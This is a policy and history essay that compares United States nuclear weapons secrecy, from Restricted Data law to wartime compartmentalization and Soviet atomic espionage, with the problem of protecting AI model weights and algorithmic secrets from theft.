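# Restricted Data and nuclear weapons secrecy as a precedent for protecting AI model weights

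## What is kept secret in a bomb design and in an AI model

Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, United States law has classed information about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data. The category covers the design of the weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and the use of that material for energy. This information is secret by law from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The rule is part of a larger system of clearances, guarded laboratories and compartmentalized work, which spies, careless employees and independent researchers have tested since the 1940s.

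Some researchers and officials ask whether the most capable AI models need protection comparable to that given to nuclear weapons secrets. Private companies build these models, and the most valuable part of each is its weights, a file of numbers that a thief can copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, place AI beside nuclear, chemical and biological technology, as a technology with both civilian uses and a capacity for mass destruction. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, start from wartime Los Alamos, the hidden New Mexico town where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and ask what it would take to guard an equally important AI project. Using the nuclear record to inform such plans first requires knowing what each kind of programme has to hide.

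### Ideas, records and materials

A weapons programme or an AI company holds ideas, technical records, and scarce materials or machines, and it can lose each in a different way. An idea is a principle or method short enough to remember, so anyone who knows it can take it with them when they leave, and a clever outsider can discover it independently. A complete technical record is the full set of drawings, specifications, computer codes or data from which a competent stranger could reproduce the product without repeating the research. Hardly anyone could memorise one, so a thief has to copy it, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. Scarce materials and machines are physical objects, so their owner can count them, watch who buys them and notice when any are missing.

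In a bomb programme, the ideas are the physical principles of a weapon and the methods for making its material. The record is the design file of a particular weapon, and the material is enriched uranium or plutonium. Someone who steals the design file still has to obtain the fissile material and build the device. A file stolen from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first bombs, would have saved a rival much of the research but very little of the construction. Tschirhart and Stockton put the project's workforce at nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers.

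An AI company's ideas are its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods it uses to train and run its models. Its technical record is the weights. Its scarce equipment is computing hardware, chiefly the specialised chips in data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium and want states to know where the advanced ones are, much as states track fissile material. They treat protecting the weights as a separate problem of information security.

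| What secrecy guards | In a bomb programme | What a thief still needs | In an AI company | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Physical principles, production methods | A design, fissile material, factories | Algorithmic secrets | Data, engineers, chips for training |
| Complete technical record | Design files | Fissile material, factories | Model weights | Code and chips to run the model |
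| Scarce material or machine | Enriched uranium, plutonium | A design and the means to build it | Computing power | Weights, or the methods and data to train them |

Model weights are only partly comparable to a bomb's design file. The design file describes a weapon that still has to be built, whereas the weights are the product itself once someone loads them onto suitable machines with the code to run them. Weights are as easy to copy as a drawing and nearly as ready to use as a finished device, and nothing in a bomb programme has both properties.

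### What a thief gains from the weights

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large set of simple arithmetic operations. Its architecture determines the operations and their order, and its weights are numbers used in those operations. Training starts with more or less random weights. The developer's software feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers don't write the final weights themselves, and there are far too many for anyone to memorize.

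*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, studies the theft of weights using interviews with 32 experts and evidence from real attacks. It sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and matches them with five security levels that later writers on AI security have adopted.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to figures RAND collected, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading 2023 model, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To run a stolen model, the thief would need only its architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At that price, $78 million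 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models are now old and the figures have changed, but training is still a large one-time cost, while each later use costs little by comparison.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this once a thief is running a copy on other machines. The thief can also fine-tune the copy by training it further on examples they choose.

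The size of model weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. Weights can run to terabytes, though Tschirhart and Stockton add that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A two-terabyte file crosses a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours, but takes about six months if the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly for this reason, and partly because most people who use them at work do not need to read the whole file. The company can give them an interface that does not expose the file.

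A company has to guard its model's weights while they are in use. Weapon designers could lock their drawings in a safe overnight, but a commercial model answers customers at all hours from servers that hold the weights. Those answers are also useful to a rival. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so copies some of its ability without obtaining its weights. The RAND study's lead author, Sella Nevo, told Tschirhart and Stockton in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

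### Algorithmic secrets and open-weight models

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model but usually can't make the next one without also knowing the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of weights, defines these methods as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model faster and cheaper to run.

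Their example of a valuable secret of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards answers people rate highly. A rival that learned of it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Such methods have a large effect overall. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year.

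The value of a stolen method depends on who has it. A training recipe is of little direct use to a group without chips, data and engineers, though the group might sell it to someone better equipped. A well-supplied state or company may prefer the recipe to the weights. Methods can also make up for having fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models, according to public reports, competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. However, DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, not the earlier experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

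Methods are also harder to keep secret than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread over source code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. The central mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. In this respect algorithmic secrets resemble the ideas of a bomb programme quite closely, and the history of what scientists carried in their heads applies more directly to them than to weights.

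Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. RAND left these models out of its study because guarding one copy of a freely available file protects nothing. A developer that wants to keep a model's weights secret therefore has to decide this before releasing them. A leak can have the same practical result as a release, and RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A developer that publishes its weights may still keep its training data and methods secret, although others can learn some of the methods from the weights.

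### Classification by executive order

Most American government secrets are classified under an executive order. Nuclear weapons information is the notable exception, as Lauren Harper observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Barack Obama signed the current order, Executive Order 13526, on 29 December 2009, and no later one appears to have replaced it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cited it as the basis for automatic declassification, and Harper linked to it as the governing text on 18 September 2026.

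The full order is available as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under its first section, an official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret in the first place.
- The United States government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had someone produce it on the government's behalf.
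- The information falls into one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt is supposed to choose the lower level or not classify the information at all. The official also sets a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The Atomic Energy Act governs Restricted Data instead.

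The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates hold original classification authority, and some of them may delegate it in writing. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an Air Force notice that refers to hundreds of such officials. Far more people apply these officials' decisions by carrying the markings over when they reuse classified material in a new document, which is called derivative classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with usable figures.

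A model that a private company has trained with its own money and staff apparently cannot be classified under the order, because the government does not own or control the weights and nobody produced them on its behalf. The order's definition of "information" contains the same limit, so it excludes the company's file too. The model could otherwise qualify. A powerful model could plausibly count as a technological matter relating to national security, and it would pass the damage test if an official could describe what a hostile state might do with a stolen copy. A company's algorithmic secrets are excluded for the same reason as its weights. This is an inference, since the order predates such models and does not mention them, but its wording leaves little room for another reading.

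A model that a company builds under a government contract could qualify as information produced for the government. So could a version that an agency has trained further on secret documents. The second case is more than hypothetical, since ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of War agreed with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on its classified networks. The order does not define "control", which leaves some uncertainty about models that companies and agencies develop together. The company's original copy, in its own data centre, would normally stay outside the order.

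The order's penalties are similarly limited. They apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not to an engineer with no such tie. Trade secret law protects files that a company chooses to keep secret against theft, but the company remains free to publish them. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI does not close this gap, since it relies on a voluntary framework and, as the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes, gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

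The rule for Restricted Data applies no matter who owns the information, which makes the nuclear history more than a loose analogy. That history provides evidence on whom a secrecy law can bind, especially on whether the government can silence private people about their own work. It also bears on how well secrecy resists insiders and spies, who took both ideas and documents from the bomb programme despite its strict wartime security. Finally, it gives some indication of how long secrets last once rivals know a technology is possible. This matters for both weights and methods, because if secrecy only delays a rival, its value depends on what the owner can do with the delay.

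## Scientists' self-censorship and compartmentalization, 1939 to 1945

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any law or official required them to. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process soon called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933. While living in Britain he had patented the idea and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, but his British colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work and that such secrecy was contrary to science.

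### The failed agreement of 1939

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he raised the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

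On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research in Paris. He suggested that physicists should perhaps stop publishing about fission if it turned out to release neutrons, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

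The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and had reluctantly asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

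Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless and that the scientists there had agreed to cooperate, but Joliot still chose to publish. His group believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would honour an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and, with it, their funding for nuclear power. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, gives a simpler reason, which is that the *Physical Review* had printed one letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

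The next French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups had been running such experiments. An agreement between the two might therefore have kept the results secret for a time, but each group believed that laboratories everywhere were close behind.

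### Breit's review committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing on it. Szilard asked the US government's new Advisory Committee on Uranium to act. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists, who had not yet built reputations and would lose the most by not publishing. In April 1940, an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing.

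Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on reactors. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. However, the journal's 15 June issue carried a letter from Berkeley on neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection with fission. Other physicists, some of them in Britain, saw it and protested. Leaving the decision to each author could not prevent publication by those who did not realize their results were sensitive.

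Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review of fission papers through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He asked journal editors to send him the papers before printing them. Smyth dates Breit's first proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to about the start of June. Breit usually circulated each paper to the other five members of his subcommittee, then told the editor whether to publish it. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

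Scientists earn credit by being first, and those dates now let them establish a claim to a discovery without revealing it. For example, after Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021).

Breit's scheme had no legal force. Smyth credits its success to the scientists' complete cooperation, but adds that most physicists were soon doing war research, which left few papers to review. The military situation also changed minds. In June 1940, as France was falling, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

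Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, reports that a Soviet expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals carried in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably helped bring about the later controls.

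### The graphite measurement

Historians have argued most about a withheld measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and their result suggested that graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

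In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg obtained a figure for carbon two and a half times as high as the American one. The German programme turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart and Quist suggest that the American figure might have changed the course of the German programme if the Germans had seen it.

Walker disputes this in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found that impurities accounted for part of Bothe's high reading and reported this to Army Ordnance, the office in charge. Army Ordnance knew that pure graphite could work but thought it too expensive, and a plant in occupied Norway was already producing heavy water. Walker traces the story of Bothe's disastrous mistake to Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, who told it after the war.

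Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the American and German graphite measurements. They concluded that the 1940 American figure was close to the true one largely by accident, and a repeat measurement in 1942 came out more than 60 percent higher. In their corrected figures, German industrial graphite contained two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as American graphite. The American breakthrough depended on an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and German manufacturers had lost their American supplies of petroleum coke in January 1940.

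Publishing the figure might have kept the Germans interested in graphite longer, but they would still have lacked the material. Weart notes that British scientists and the French who joined them also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, so secrecy may have hindered the Allies too.

### From the civilian committee to the Army

Breit's committee controlled what scientists published, but secrecy also limited what they could tell one another. Under compartmentalization, each person learned only the part of the secret work that the job required. Quist traces the practice to a civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, although many scientists later blamed the Army. President Roosevelt set up that committee in June 1940 under Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution.

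The committee needed to convince the Army and Navy that academics could keep secrets. Its members took an oath of allegiance, its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and its key employees needed clearance from one of the services. People were to receive only the classified information their task required. The committee's secretary later wrote that the committee had probably taken compartmentalization too far, although the practice had very likely made the services more willing to share their secrets.

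The Army took over the bomb programme in June 1942, partly because, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the programme's leaders considered it the organization best prepared to enforce secrecy. General Leslie Groves took charge that September. Under him the Manhattan Project had two rules on access to classified information:

- A person had to need the information to do the job.
- The person could have only as much of it as the job required.

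The first rule meant that a clearance alone gave no access. The second meant that even a scientist with a good reason to ask about another group's work might receive only one number from it.

Groves also kept the sites' work separate. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied reactors, and Los Alamos designed the weapons. Formal protocols governed what information the sites could exchange. The project divided factory blueprints, ordered some equipment from one place for assembly at another, and spread its purchases of raw materials among many suppliers to hide their purpose. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

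### The colloquium at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, argued for free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls on what left it. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the arrangement. Military police guarded the gates, and from December 1943 censors read residents' letters. Inside, a June 1943 policy let people see a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The library kept a list of who had access to which documents. There were no rules on conversation, though Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke.

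The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that it included too much discussion of the whole project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Staff members wore badges of a different colour from those of clerks, construction workers and less senior technical employees. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

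The arrangement relied on everyone inside the fence being trustworthy, and two of the scientists there were spying for the Soviet Union.

### What compartmentalization cost and what it gained

Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. Without it, he said, American scientists would have realized in autumn 1940 that they could separate enough of the fissionable kind of uranium for a weapon. Instead they learned this in mid-1941 from the British, who shared information more freely. He thought that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. But Szilard had fought these rules for years, and progress was slow for other reasons too. Smyth reports that the government had approved only about $300,000 of uranium research by November 1941.

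A second delay involved thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the Navy had begun developing before 1942. The Navy's scientists apparently received none of the information they requested from the bomb project, which did not take up their method until 1944. According to Szilard, Oppenheimer recommended it only after at least two scientists had broken the rules to pass on what they knew. Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested information they already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant shortened the war by a week. But secrecy can't explain the whole delay, because Groves had known of the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942.

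Compartmentalization also endangered safety. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge handled solutions of highly enriched uranium and needed to know why quantities mattered, because too much in one place can start an accidental chain reaction. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate committee that the plant's staff learned of the danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Quist calls the near-accident "alleged". J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment for it. The visitor recommended a larger safety margin, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Quist also cites the memoir of Richard Feynman, a Los Alamos physicist, as a reason to doubt Googin's account. On either account, a visit by someone from another compartment made the plant safer.

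Groves defended compartmentalization partly as a way to keep scientists focused. He testified in 1954 that if he had shown the leading scientists the whole project, they would have drifted from one interesting problem to another. Secrecy also protected the project from Congress. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes how Representative Albert Engel threatened in February 1945 to attack the budget unless officials told him what the money was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave in. Withholding the information may have saved time, but it also meant the project escaped ordinary oversight.

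The system had mixed results in protecting the secret itself. Few people even at the top of the government knew the project's purpose before Hiroshima. Yet *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports more than 1,500 wartime leak investigations. Oppenheimer said in 1945 that probably every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the Oak Ridge enrichment plant and told alarmed officials that they had deduced what the Americans were making. Such guesses revealed the project's aim, but not the technical detail needed to repeat it.

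### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed that the weapon existed, and the government had to decide what else to make public. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written a technical and administrative history of the project for this purpose. On 2 August, Groves, Stimson and others had debated whether to release it. According to Wellerstein, the British representatives strongly resisted, and a 1943 agreement required their country's consent. President Truman decided to release the report after the second bombing, and the government published it on 12 August.

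The Smyth Report drew the first official line between what people could and could not say about the bomb. It covered the basic science, the committees and their budgets, but left out the details of weapon design. It even disclosed that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than scientists had thought, the finding Fermi had reluctantly withheld in 1940. Heisenberg studied the report before he began blaming Bothe for Germany's rejection of graphite. In a foreword, Groves wrote that the report contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorization risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

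In November a committee of project scientists wrote more graded rules for releasing documents. That autumn, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who opposed scientific secrecy set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. *Openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts that the War Department objected. Groves's warning was clear enough for people who had worked on the project, but much less clear for anyone who could work out the same facts independently.

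## What spies took from the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1950

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union, a wartime ally of the United States. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that General Groves's security force caught none of them, though it listened to telephone calls and read the mail. In 1944 Army officials thought they had kept foreign spies out of the bomb project. Their internal history of the project, in a passage reported by Aftergood (2014), claimed that "prompt action" had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. They were right about Germany and Japan, whose agents learned only rumours, but wrong about the Soviet Union.

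### The British papers of 1941

The Soviet Union's first detailed information came from government offices in London. In July 1941 MAUD, a British committee of physicists, reported that a uranium bomb was possible and might take two or three years to build. The report reached Moscow that autumn. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* names John Cairncross as the likely source. He was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British official who knew of the committee's work. Cairncross belonged to the "Cambridge Five", Britons who had met at Cambridge University in the 1930s and spied for the Soviet Union. Another of the five, the diplomat Donald Maclean, reported a possible bomb at about the same time. Cairncross denied passing atomic secrets, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that KGB files released in the 1990s confirmed his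 role.

Nobody in Moscow acted on the report for months. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, says this was because German troops were advancing on the city and because Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap. In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, wrote to warn Stalin of the danger after noticing that British and American journals had stopped publishing on fission. Stalin ordered a modest research project that September, after further intelligence about German work.

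### The spies inside the project

Klaus Fuchs, a communist physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while working on British atomic research. He went to the United States with a team of British scientists, helped design the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, and joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in 1944. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) writes in *Oscar Seborer* that hardly any other senior researcher knew as much about both weapon design and the production of fissile material. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work on its bomb programme and continued to pass secrets intermittently.

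Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached Soviet intelligence in November 1944. He supplied less than Fuchs, but his information confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed information through his wife, Ruth, to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg, an engineer, ran a network of industrial spies but never worked for the Manhattan Project.

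The public did not know who the fourth Los Alamos spy was until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him as Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had studied electrical engineering. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Needleman claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". However, a 1947 KGB message described Seborer's group as hardly used, and nobody has established what he gave the Soviets.

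George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, and became an agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The American Army later drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the Allied reactor project in Canada. He visited the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago several times in 1944 and met Groves on one of those trips.

| Spy | Position and access | Kind of material | Route to Moscow | Exposure | Outcome |
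|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist on the British team, with scientific staff access at Los Alamos | Weapon design, uranium enrichment, early hydrogen bomb work | Soviet handlers in Britain, the courier Harry Gold in America | Confession, January 1950 | Nearly a decade in prison |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Weapon design | Direct approach, then couriers | FBI, early 1950s; public, 1995 | No trial |
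| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos, with access for his job | Components from his workshop | Ruth Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg | June 1950 | 15-year sentence, of which he served about nine and a half |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, with access for his job | Unknown; he worked on electronics | Isidore Needleman | FBI, 1955; public, 2019 | Left in 1951, no trial |
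| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge | Production of nuclear materials | Soviet military intelligence | Public, 2007 | Left in 1948, no trial |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada, visitor to Chicago | Reactor research, small uranium samples | Soviet military intelligence in Canada | September 1945 | Ten-year sentence |
| John Cairncross | Private secretary in London | Government papers | Soviet embassy in London | Confession, 1960s | Immunity |
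| Donald Maclean | Diplomat, and British liaison with the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and 1948 | Policy information | Soviet handlers | Flight, 1951 | No trial |

The full list of spies is probably longer. The journalist Sarah Pruitt includes Melita Norwood, secretary to a director of the British bomb project, who passed information to Soviet agents throughout the war and into the 1970s. The Department of Energy includes Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist in Canada who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and always denied spying. In summer 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit this person but never learned who it was.

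### Why vetting failed

Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project on the basis of a British assurance. He had become a British subject in 1942 and had already worked on secret research, so the Army accepted him as an ally's cleared scientist without repeating the investigation. American secrecy therefore depended on how well the British government judged its own staff, and the British had misjudged Fuchs, who began spying more than two years before he reached Los Alamos.

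Ideology was the usual motive. Most of the spies volunteered, and money mattered little to them, so a search for debts or unexplained income would have missed them. Greenglass later described himself as young, stupid and immature, "but I was a good Communist". Nunn May's lawyer told the court that Churchill's promises of technical help to Russia had influenced his client.

Screening for political beliefs would have produced many false alarms. The American Communist Party had thousands of members, a disproportionate number of them highly educated, and many physicists had belonged to it before the war. Some were willing to spy, but most were not. The Department of Energy considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet agents out altogether.

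Counterintelligence had some success when investigators could watch the Soviet side of a contact. In February 1943 they learned of approaches to physicists at Berkeley, put the scientists under surveillance and had some of them drafted into the military, away from sensitive work. In Chicago the FBI saw a Soviet officer, Arthur Adams, meeting the chemist Clarence Hiskey. Agents searched Adams's apartment in 1944 and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Adams still escaped to the Soviet Union, and The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts that prosecutors never charged Hiskey.

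Seborer's later career shows how little a background check could establish. In August 1949 the commander of a Navy sonar laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the decision three weeks later and asked for more investigation. Officials had found his family's communist connections but, according to Klehr and Haynes, had no hint of espionage. He moved to another Navy job, left it in June 1951, and sailed for Europe a month later.

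### Gouzenko, Venona and the missing trials

The first exposure came in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that identified Nunn May. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier, defected the same year, which led the KGB to shut down many of its American networks.

Most of the Los Alamos spies had lost their access by then or soon would, because the Army was sending its wartime staff home. The KGB tried to get them back in. It offered to pay for Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago, which rejected him, and in 1947 it discussed returning Seborer to Los Alamos. Seborer applied for a civilian job there that May but withdrew his application a month later.

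The second source of exposure was Venona, the American effort to decipher intelligence cables that Soviet offices had sent between 1940 and 1948. The encryption was unbreakable if each key was used only once, but some of the keys had been duplicated, which allowed codebreakers to decipher some messages after years of work. They identified a 1944 message containing a report by Fuchs only weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. Fuchs confessed to British investigators in January 1950. Investigators then got from Fuchs to Gold, from Gold to Greenglass, and from Greenglass to the Rosenbergs, all within about six months.

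The arrests stopped there because the Rosenbergs refused to name anyone else. A court sentenced them to death, apparently in part because officials hoped to make them talk, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953. Ruth Greenglass, who had carried information herself, never faced charges, because her husband had cooperated.

Two of the four Los Alamos spies confessed and went to prison, but Hall and Seborer were never tried. Hall admitted nothing, and although decrypted Venona cables pointed to him, the government would not reveal Venona in open court. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1954 and 1955 from Jack Childs, an informant who, with his brother Morris, had penetrated the leadership of the American Communist Party. Aggressive questioning about Seborer could have exposed Childs, and Seborer was already living in the Soviet bloc.

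### How the Soviet project used stolen data

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, first saw the British report in late 1942. He told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, but he could not tell his colleagues how he knew. According to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of Holloway's research, Kurchatov suggested promising lines of work at meetings and let the physicists investigate them independently. They came to admire his scientific intuition, and some supposed that another secret group was solving the same problems.

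Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, had sketches of the American device by summer 1945 but not all the calculations behind them. He told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that his team had "to do all the sums ourselves", in case the material was disinformation. The team used the stolen documents to check its own work and to see which problems were worth attempting. The documents also contained measurements the team could not yet make, because Soviet laboratories had no plutonium.

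The Soviet physicists could follow the material because they already knew the field well. A reader without their training would have learned much less from Fuchs's reports. Before the German invasion, Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated how much uranium a bomb would require. They drew on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls also based his secret advice to the British government on that paper.

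For most of the war, Soviet spies gathered more intelligence on the bomb than their government had interest in using. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the weapon worked, and two weeks later he made the bomb the state's highest priority. Khariton's team had been developing its own design, but he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American one because it had already worked. The physicist Peter Kapitsa objected that the American approach was slow and expensive, and he soon left the project.

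The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. The Department of Energy calls it virtually identical in design to the device the United States had exploded in New Mexico four years earlier. Two years later Khariton's team tested a bomb of its own design, which he said was much smaller and twice as powerful. The team had copied the American design first to save time and reduce the risk of a failed test, for which, Khariton recalled, they expected to be punished.

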